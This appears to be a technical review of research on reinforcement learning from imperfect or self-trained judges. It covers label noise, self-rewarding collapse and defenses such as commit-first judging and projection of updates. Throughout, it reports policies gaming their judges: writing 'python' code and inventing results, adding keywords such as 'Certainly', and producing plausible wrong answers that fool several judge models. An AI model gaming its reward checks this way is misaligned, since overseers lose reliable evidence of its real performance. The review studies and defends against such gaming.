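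Lv and colleagues also tested open-ended requests, using reward models with different accuracies instead of artificial flips. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. A policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model won only slightly more often than one trained with a 75% accurate model, by a net 4%. A policy trained with a 65% accurate model did much worse.

### Flipping a group or a single answer

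Errors at the same overall rate can have different effects depending on which verdicts are wrong together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared several error patterns on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. They trained on 374 problems and evaluated on 90. The table shows the best validation score (essentially the share of tests passed) when 10% of the test results were wrong.

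| Results that flip together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group of programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips that affected the whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while flips of individual programs or results lowered it by 3 to 4.6 points. Most of the rows with flips come from only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Lv and colleagues had expected the reverse. They flipped whole questions because they thought flipping single answers would only make rewards sparser and slow learning.

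GRPO's formula gives a reason for the pattern. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability e, the expected advantages are 1 − 2e times the correct ones. In a group of eight programs with one correct, the correct program should get an advantage of 2.65. Its expected advantage falls to 2.12 if the whole group's rewards have a 10% chance of being flipped together, and to 1.86 if each reward has a 10% chance of being flipped separately. The second figure is lower because wrongly accepting any of the other seven programs makes the correct program's acceptance less unusual. Separate flips can also create differences in a group where all programs are equally good, whereas flipping the whole group leaves the rewards tied and produces no update.

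Plesner and colleagues tested higher rates of whole-group flips on Qwen3-8B. Its average score late in training stayed within one point of the error-free result at rates up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at rates up to 30%, and at 20% the data are consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points. Part of the model's tolerance for flips may come from a penalty for answers without a code block, which the flips did not change and which kept training the policy to use the right format.

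Random errors can do much more harm under other training settings. *Checking the Checkers* reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from independent flips in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which also proposes a correction for such errors. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping, the usual limit on how far one batch can shift the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. The large losses are compatible with Rad and colleagues' theory, which predicts lower final accuracy under a KL penalty and has no guarantee for runs that stop early.

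Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models, or judges, that predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3-8B reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score later fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct test results, so a high true-positive rate did not guarantee good training, though each result comes from one run.

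### Labels copied from the model's own mistakes

Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so a problem with wrong rewards in one round usually had correct ones in the next. A model's real mistakes are more persistent. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested labels that stay wrong by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made from its own wrong answers. The policy earned a reward for repeating the mistake in the key and nothing for the correct answer.

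Earlier researchers had created this data set and reported that training on it gave accuracy within 5% of that from correct labels. Zhu and Kang checked it with GPT-5 Pro, answer-matching software and manual inspection, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original software had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed these cases and kept 12,769 problems.

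After three passes through the cleaned data with GRPO, the policy was less accurate than one trained on correct labels by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

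This did not show in the training reward, which was on average 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the policy already tended to produce the answers those labels marked as correct. The policy's answers also became less varied. On a single attempt, the trained policy was more accurate than the untrained model, but with several attempts per problem it was less likely to find a correct answer. Zhu and Kang describe this as a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the policy for mistakes it already tends to make and gives it little incentive to try anything else.

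Youden's J measures how misleading such a key is. In the earlier example, the policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time and makes the same mistake 70% of the time. If the key lists that mistake as the correct answer, the true-positive rate is 0, the false-positive rate is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and J is −0.875. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that accuracy on this question will fall to zero.

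Accuracy on new problems fell much less, probably because training on a wrong answer can still teach habits that help on other problems, such as finishing the solution and putting the result in a box. The theory doesn't include this effect because it treats each prompt separately. The wrong number itself applies only to its own problem. A judge with a general misconception could do more damage, because the mistake it teaches would apply to many new problems.

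Random labels did more harm in this study than labels from the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the answer key, the policy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Almost no answer matches a random number, so in nearly every group all the answers get the same reward. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match, it receives an advantage of 3.9, and the policy learns from a wrong answer. This failure is easy to notice because the training reward stays low.

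*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports milder effects from a similar test. The label for each corrupted problem was the most frequent wrong answer among 96 samples. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all of the labels were wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems. The Qwen result is consistent with Zhu and Kang, whose policy also beat the untrained model on a single attempt but did worse than one trained on correct labels. Some of the supposedly wrong labels may also have been correct, if the software that checked them made the kind of mistakes Zhu and Kang found.

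Human mistakes can have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Lv and colleagues found little harm from 40% wrong rewards, while Zhu and Kang measured a loss even at 10%. Zhu and Kang object that random flips poorly represent errors in practice, where software usually compares answers with a fixed key and makes the same error each time. *Checking the Checkers* resolves the conflict similarly, by distinguishing random flips from the model's own wrong answers.

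The training schedules support this explanation. Lv and colleagues report 150 training steps with 128 questions each, or about 19,000 of their 57,000 problems, so the policy probably saw few questions more than once. A flip also rewarded every wrong answer to a question equally, so it favored no particular mistake. Zhu and Kang trained their policy on its problems three times, and the key rewarded the same wrong answer each time.

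Under the DPO formula, label errors with the same average rate can have different effects, depending on how they are spread across pairs. If every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the best margin is 1.39 on every pair, and the policy learns the right order for all of them. If instead the judge errs 5% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 80% of the time on the rest, the average error rate is still 20%, but the best margin is 2.94 on the first group and −1.39 on the second. The policy becomes more confident where the judge is reliable and learns the wrong order on the remaining fifth of the pairs.

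Self-evaluation resembles the second case, because a self-judge tends to share the policy's mistakes. Further training then repeats the error instead of averaging it out.

Zhu and Kang's experiment differs from self-evaluation in two ways that have opposite effects. Their wrong labels always reject the correct answer, whereas a self-judge may accept both the correct answer and the mistake. J would then be close to zero, and the policy would stagnate on that question instead of getting worse. However, the correct labels in their mixtures came from an outside answer key, which could correct the policy on problems it usually got wrong. A self-judge's correct labels fall mostly on questions the policy already answers well, so the policy learns less from them. A self-judge that is wrong 10% of the time could therefore lower performance by more than the 1.5 points they measured at that rate.

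## When does a model learn to satisfy its own judge without getting better?

If a judge reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to write that kind more often. This mistake by the judge is an *exploitable error*. A judge with a high Youden's J can still make exploitable errors, because J averages over all wrong answers.

### One wrong pattern among many

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are correct, 20% share one wrong pattern, such as leaving out the last step, and 70% contain various other mistakes. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, all the answers with the pattern and 10% of the rest. It accepts 0.27/0.9 = 30% of all wrong answers, so J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the judge's errors were random, a J of 0.6 would mean slower but steady improvement. But here answers with the pattern receive an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for correct answers,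 and the policy starts out writing them twice as often as correct ones.

The table shows the ideal policy under a KL penalty. This policy weights each starting probability by e^(r/β), so a smaller β lets it move further from its starting point.

| β | Correct | Wrong pattern | Other mistakes | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 16% | 35% | 49% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
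| 0.3 | 23% | 65% | 11% | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 84% | 0% | 0.98 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

The reward rises in every row, but accuracy peaks at about 23%, when J reaches zero, and then falls. The judge treats each kind of answer the same way throughout. J falls only because the judge accepts a growing share of the policy's wrong answers. Rad and colleagues' guarantee requires J to stay positive, but here training makes it negative.

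A wrong pattern can displace correct answers even if it receives no more reward than they do. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, giving each a reward of 1. They derive a condition for the wrong answers' share of accepted answers to grow. For a toy policy with three answers (correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected), each with its own logit, the condition is that the accepted wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. The policy samples the more probable answer more often, so it reinforces that answer more. In a real network the answers share weights, and a wrong answer can also gain because it is easier to learn.

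Moya and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepted, along with some answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

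### Which errors a policy exploits

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect verifier one at a time. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, starting from an accuracy of about 20%. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Error in the verifier | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% |
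| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 93.0% | 85.2% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The false rejections did little damage because the policy could avoid them by changing its format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. False acceptances did more damage when they followed a rule than when they were random.

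The two keywords had different effects because the policy learned a way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", it began with the word, then worked through the sum as usual. With "python", it wrote code it couldn't run, then made up a result. At first, an ordinary attempt at a sum earned a reward only about 20% of the time, while an answer containing the keyword always earned one.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases to find out what makes an error exploitable. The outcome depended largely on how often the phrase appeared before training and on its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. One that appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers left the policy with 2% accuracy. Another had nearly the same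 conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial answers, and it did almost no harm because it became rarer as the policy learned to answer correctly. Phrases that tended to appear in correct answers spread even if they were rare at first, and learning then stalled because nearly every answer earned the reward.

The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although it let through fewer wrong answers. The "python" rule caused a collapse even though few answers contained the word at first. But when the verifier applied the rule only half the time, the policy no longer exploited it. This fits the first example, where the wrong pattern takes over because it earns a higher average reward than a correct answer. These rules are artificial, and a real judge may have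 several weaknesses that interact.

### More acceptance at the same accuracy

The judge in these experiments was a program. Zhou instead trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts, again on GSM8K and without written reasoning in the answers. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them, and Zhou paired one it accepted with one it rejected for DPO. Training ran for two rounds of 128 questions each.

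When the judge is the only source of information about correctness, the training record can't show whether such a procedure works. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, answers and verdicts then look exactly the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Zhou therefore checked the policy's answers to 1,319 test questions against a hidden answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

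Zhou then repeated the training with the answer key in place of the self-judge. The gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. The small gain with correct labels also indicates that this short training could do little to improve the policy in any case.

A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and clearly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. They also convinced other models not used in the training. The table shows results from one of the three runs.

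| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (self-judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Requiring three judges from different developers to agree was hardly stricter than using Llama alone. According to Zhou, this is because all three respond to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer more plausible improves its chances with each of them. When the panel was used as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy did not change.

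### How large the gap can become

The *judge-truth gap* is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let p be the share of correct answers and a the share accepted, and write TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

$$a = p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting p gives the gap:

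$$a - p = (1-p)\,\text{FPR} - p\,(1-\text{TPR}) \;\le\; 1-p$$

The first term counts wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, where it equals the policy's error rate.

Before training, the policy in Zhou's experiment had an accuracy of 0.21, so the gap could be at most 0.79. It was already 0.51 because the untrained judge accepted many wrong answers, and training widened it to 0.74. When the same model was allowed to reason in writing, it answered 84% of a related set of questions correctly, so the gap could be at most 0.16. After self-training, it was 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that test, so the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept.

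With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs. Acceptance rose from about 65% to 81–86% in those runs and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy stayed about the same in all five. A Llama policy showed a weaker effect because its self-judge was stricter from the start.

A hard task can lower the policy's accuracy, as suppressing written reasoning did. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B use full reasoning to write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then select the one it rated best. No training took place. The selected programs passed the hidden tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt, but the judge-truth gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59.

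High accuracy at the start of training offers less protection than one might infer from the formula, because the limit rises if accuracy falls. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to solve GSM8K problems with written reasoning and rewarded it according to its own probability that an answer was correct. The judge shared the policy's weights, so it changed as the policy trained. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with an answer key. When they trained for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Adding three frozen models from other developers to the judge did not prevent the drop, but including the true answer in 1% of the judge's prompts largely did.

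### A better judge or a weaker policy?

A developer worried about exploitation could look for an accurate judge or for one more capable than the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of its capability relative to the policy by training two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against various frozen judges, in 12 combinations.

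Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The *fooled fraction* is how much the false-positive rate rose during training, as a share of the most it could have risen. The table covers the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
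|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 83% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 85% | 21% |

Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across families, size was a poor predictor, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%.

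The evidence on the capability gap is weaker. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over a 1.5B policy, yet the 0.5B policy fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. A second pair of combinations showed the same pattern, so a judge's lead over the policy does not alone explain how quickly the policy fools it. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. Kenton and colleagues' finding that a weaker judge is fooled sooner fits either explanation, because weakening the judge lowers both its accuracy and its lead.

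The combination closest to self-judgement paired the 1.5B policy with a judge of the same size and family. In that combination, the fooled fraction reached 97% and accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. None of the 12 combinations raised accuracy by more than four points. With an answer key as the reward, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points and the 0.5B policy showed no clear gain. The lack of progress can therefore be attributed to the judges only for the 1.5B policy.

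### Answering before judging

In Zhou's remedy, the judge first commits to its own answer, then accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. This change cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012 on the trained policy's answers to 128 questions. About 90 of those answers were wrong, so the lower rate corresponds to roughly one accepted mistake.

Committing first works because the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Let s be the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, then

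$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B's independent accuracy is about 93%, so the limit on the share of wrong answers it accepts is 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same question often differ. The formula can also test whether a judge is independent. If a judge's output describes recomputing every result but the judge accepts 72% of wrong answers, ten times the limit, it must be taking its "own" answer from the policy.

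The method also prevented the inflation during training. When Zhou repeated the self-training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. But the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

The limit was this low only because the policy could not reason in writing. If it can, s is likely to be much smaller and the limit gives little protection. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) names this weakness in its title. In the programming test, committing first narrowed the gap for an 8B judge from 0.38 to 0.23, but widened it for the 1.7B judge from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. Using a different model as the judge would help only if it made different mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that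 more accurate models share more errors.

### Tasks with no single answer

Essays and medical advice can't be checked by matching them to a committed answer, because two good responses may have hardly a sentence in common. Programs are an intermediate case, because many different programs can solve the same problem. Recent large models are still poor at judging their own programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro reached AUCs of only 0.62 and 0.64 when distinguishing their own correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the tests.

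Open-ended tasks also lack a hidden answer key, so researchers measure progress with a stronger judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. GPT-4o-mini's score on those questions kept rising to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. Stricter grading could explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was always rewarded, reduced this fall to 16.4 points.

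A stronger judge can also be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained smaller judges on a large model's preferences, then trained policies against those judges. Policies easily exploited the judges that gave verdicts without reasoning. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with the large model, but they did it by writing adversarial answers that also fooled the judges of a popular benchmark. A high score from an independent judge is therefore weak evidence of quality if the same kind of answer can fool that judge.

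Kenton and colleagues give the judge a critique of each solution instead of a reference answer. The policy writes the solution and then the critique, and a weaker frozen judge reads both before deciding whether to accept the solution. The critic gets more reward when the judge rejects the solution, so training encourages it to point out mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss. In their experiments with Gemini models on competition mathematics, peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with an answer key. The larger benefit came later in training, when accuracy fell without the critic but held steady with it.

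The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs, it won on almost every prompt by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. They chose mathematics because they could check the results. Faults in an essay may be harder for a critic to expose than a mistake in a calculation.

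## What happens when the judge changes along with the policy?

A policy can learn to exploit a frozen judge's weaknesses because they don't change. Updating the judge along with the policy creates a different problem, because each update that changes the answers can also change the verdicts that label the next round.

Suppose training on a faulty label has made the policy more likely to give 418 as the answer to 17 × 24. The update adjusts weights that the model also uses for grading, so in the next round the judge may accept 418 more often too. Each acceptance adds another label in favour of the mistake. Improvements can spread in the same way. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training on answers also made the judge slightly more accurate.

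### The direction of an update

Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for whether an update to the answers helps or harms the judge. Let L_judge be a loss that falls as the judge's verdicts move towards the oracle's, and let g_judge be its gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss that trains the answers. One step changes the weights by −ηg, and for a small learning rate η,

$$L_{\text{judge}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{judge}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{judge}} \cdot g$$

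The judge improves if the dot product of g_judge and g is positive and gets worse if it is negative. For a model with two weights, let g_judge be (1, 0) and the step size η be 0.1. If accurate labels give g = (2, 1), the product is 2 and the judge's loss falls by about 0.2. If wrong labels change g to (−1, 1), the product is −1 and the loss rises by about 0.1. More exactly, if the product is −γ or lower, the loss is certain to rise for any η below 2γ/(M‖g‖²), where M bounds how quickly g_judge changes as the weights move.

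This result covers one step on a fixed batch of answers. It doesn't show that inaccurate labels make the product negative, or that a slightly worse judge then produces worse labels. Zhu and colleagues leave a theorem about full collapse to future work. A moderate rate of random errors should weaken the average update without reversing it, so the condition alone isn't enough to predict how many errors a model will tolerate.

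### Corrupting one round of labels

To follow the judge during training, Zhu and colleagues measure *self-reward fidelity*, its agreement with an oracle on answers from the current policy:

$$\text{fidelity}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here o is the oracle's reward and r_θ is the self-judge's, both between 0 and 1. If the oracle and the self-judge only accept or reject answers, fidelity is the share of answers on which they agree. Estimating it takes few labels. With 32 oracle labels per checkpoint, the estimates averaged 90.5% for a stable run and 73.3% for a deteriorating one, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points.

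Their main experiments trained models to answer questions safely, with GPT-5 as the oracle. Llama-3.1-8B started with 89.9% safe answers and a fidelity of 84.8%. The researchers flipped a chosen share of the self-judge's correct labels in the first round, then continued training in two runs, one judged by the current model and the other by a frozen copy of the initial model. Both runs shared the first update, so any later difference came from the judge. The table shows how many points the share of safe answers changed over three rounds.

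| Correct labels flipped in round 1 | Fidelity of the round 1 labels | Change in round 1, shared | Change in rounds 2 and 3, co-updated judge | Change in rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

With 15% of the correct labels flipped, the policy lost only half a point in the first update. Almost all the damage came later, after the flipping had stopped but the judge had changed. With 5% and 10% flipped, the first update even improved the answers, but quality fell afterwards. The frozen judge largely stopped the damage from growing, though it did not repair the initial damage.

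The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. With 20% of the correct labels flipped, the later loss with a co-updated judge was 9.2 points, which is less than at 15%, although more errors should do more harm. With a frozen judge, the loss at 20% was 0.4 points. The difference between the two judges is much larger than the irregularity between 15% and 20%.

These results help explain why random flips did so little harm when unit tests or answer keys supplied the rewards. A unit test gives the same verdict on a given answer however the policy changes, so later labels can correct an earlier mistake, whereas a judge updated along with the policy can learn to repeat it. Training improved when Zhu and colleagues corrected some of the self-judge's errors instead of adding new ones. The share of safe answers reached 95.6% and fidelity 95.0%, compared with 92.2% and 91.1% in ordinary self-rewarding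 training.

### A collapse without tampering

In three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, with no flipped labels or altered prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% and its fidelity from 71.8% to 44.4%. With CREAM's correction for unreliable labels, the share of safe answers still fell, to 56.4%.

At the start, this judge agreed with the oracle less often than a judge that accepted every answer, since 88.6% of the answers were safe. By the end, its Youden's J must have been negative. If 45.4% of answers are good and the judge is right about 44.4% of all answers, J lies between −0.19 and −0.02, regardless of how its mistakes are split between good and bad answers. When J is negative, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that further training will lower quality.

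Zhu and colleagues describe a range of initial fidelity over which training changes from improving a model to making it worse. The 8B model's score was about the same after three rounds when its initial fidelity was 80.6%, but fell 6.1 points when it was 76.3%. The 3B model improved only when the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong labels, which raised its initial fidelity to about 80%. The change occurred at similar levels of fidelity in both models, although they needed different amounts of correction.

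That level doesn't apply to other tasks. On the ARC science questions, Qwen3-4B started with a fidelity of 78.5% and still improved, from 32.2% to 34.6% correct answers, perhaps because agreement means something different when most answers are wrong. Fidelity of 78.5% with 32.2% correct answers implies a J of at least 0.33, whereas fidelity of 71.8% with 88.6% safe answers, as in the 3B model, is compatible with any J from −0.19 to 0.68.

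Changing only the training prompts could also cause collapse, and in such runs the self-labelled updates pointed in directions that made the judge worse.

### Removing the updates that move verdicts

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, *Projection Decoupling Defense*, reduces the part of each update that would change the judge's verdicts. It uses a small set of *probes*, which are questions with answers from the initial model. For each probe i, the software computes the judge's log-odds of accepting the answer, and the gradient of those log-odds:

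$$v_i(\theta) = \log P_\theta(\text{accept} \mid x_i, y_i) - \log P_\theta(\text{reject} \mid x_i, y_i), \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta v_i(\theta)$$

The vectors g_i are the directions in which a small change of weights affects these verdicts. The columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all these directions. If Δ is the update that the optimiser proposes, the software applies

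$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad g_i \cdot \hat\Delta = (1-\alpha)\, g_i \cdot \Delta$$

Setting α = 0.5 halves the predicted change in every probe's verdict. Suppose the model has two weights, the only probe has gradient (1, 0), and the optimiser's update is (0.4, 0.3). The software applies (0.2, 0.3) instead, keeping the second component the same because that component doesn't affect the verdict. The researchers used 16 probes and recomputed the gradients at the start of each round. The calculation requires no oracle labels.

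On ordinary training data, 84.4% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers were safe after three rounds with the remedy, compared with 45.4% without it. Fidelity was 67.9%, compared with 44.4%. The remedy prevented most of the collapse, but both scores still ended below their starting values. Three stronger models, which had improved without the remedy, ended 0.2–0.3 points lower with it.

Part of the benefit comes from taking smaller steps. After training without protection, 74.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to tampered prompts were safe, compared with 85.2% with protection. Removing randomly chosen directions instead, with steps of matching size, gave 79.9%, so about half of the gain depended on choosing directions that affect verdicts.

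The method doesn't distinguish good changes to the judge from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues used oracle labels to check what it had removed from the updates of Llama-3.1-8B. On ordinary data, 45% of the removed part (by squared size) would have brought the judge closer to the oracle, 40% would have moved it further away, and the rest was unclear. On tampered prompts, 15% would have helped and 76% would have done harm. Protecting the verdicts more strongly therefore worsens results when training is going well. Setting α to 1 lowered the result on ordinary data from 91.9% to 90.5%.

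The extra computation is modest. A round took 2.4% longer, and peak memory rose from 66 to 70 gigabytes on the GPU and from 2 to 15 gigabytes on the CPU. The probes need to resemble the training task. Safety probes improved results on tampered safety prompts by 10.7 points, but by only about 3 points when the model was training on knowledge or science questions.

### Freezing the judge instead

A frozen judge can't drift at all. The table compares the options for Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds.

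| Judge | Safe answers, ordinary prompts | Fidelity, ordinary prompts | Safe answers, tampered prompts | Fidelity, tampered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-updated | 92.2% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Co-updated, with projection | 91.9% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% |
| Frozen | 91.5% | 84.8% | 87.7% | 84.8% |

On tampered prompts, the frozen judge did best. But Qwen-2.5-7B ended with more safe answers with projection (81.7%) than under a frozen judge (79.4%). Zhu and colleagues caution that these figures don't establish statistical significance, and two models are too few to recommend one method over the other.

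On ordinary prompts, the co-updated judge became more accurate while the frozen one stayed at 84.8%, but using the frozen judge lowered the policy's score by less than a point over three rounds. The loss can be larger in longer training. *J-Zero*, which ran for ten iterations, also tested a version with a frozen judge. That version improved about as much as the one with an updated judge for about three iterations, then stopped improving. It ended 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. *J-Zero* attributes the plateau to the frozen judge, whose scores no longer separate better answers from worse ones once all the policy's answers are good by its standards.

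A judge that keeps changing may start to apply the same written criterion, such as "factual accuracy", differently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this *semantic drift* and suggests anchoring the scores to a fixed, capable judge or to human labels not used in training.

### When the answers grow alike

Even an accurate judge provides a weaker training signal as the policy's answers become more similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated Yuan and colleagues' method with Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected answers in each round, and the gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine. Both kinds of answer came from the current model, so the rejected ones improved along with the chosen ones.

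Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the two answers' gradients in the DPO update by the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers, h_w and h_l:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

If the representations converge and C doesn't grow, the updates shrink towards zero. This would leave the policy where it is rather than make it worse, although Wang and colleagues call it a collapse of training. The signal hadn't vanished in their own experiment, where the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every round, from 6.0% before self-rewarding to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. A smaller gap does cause another problem, because near-ties produce more wrong labels.

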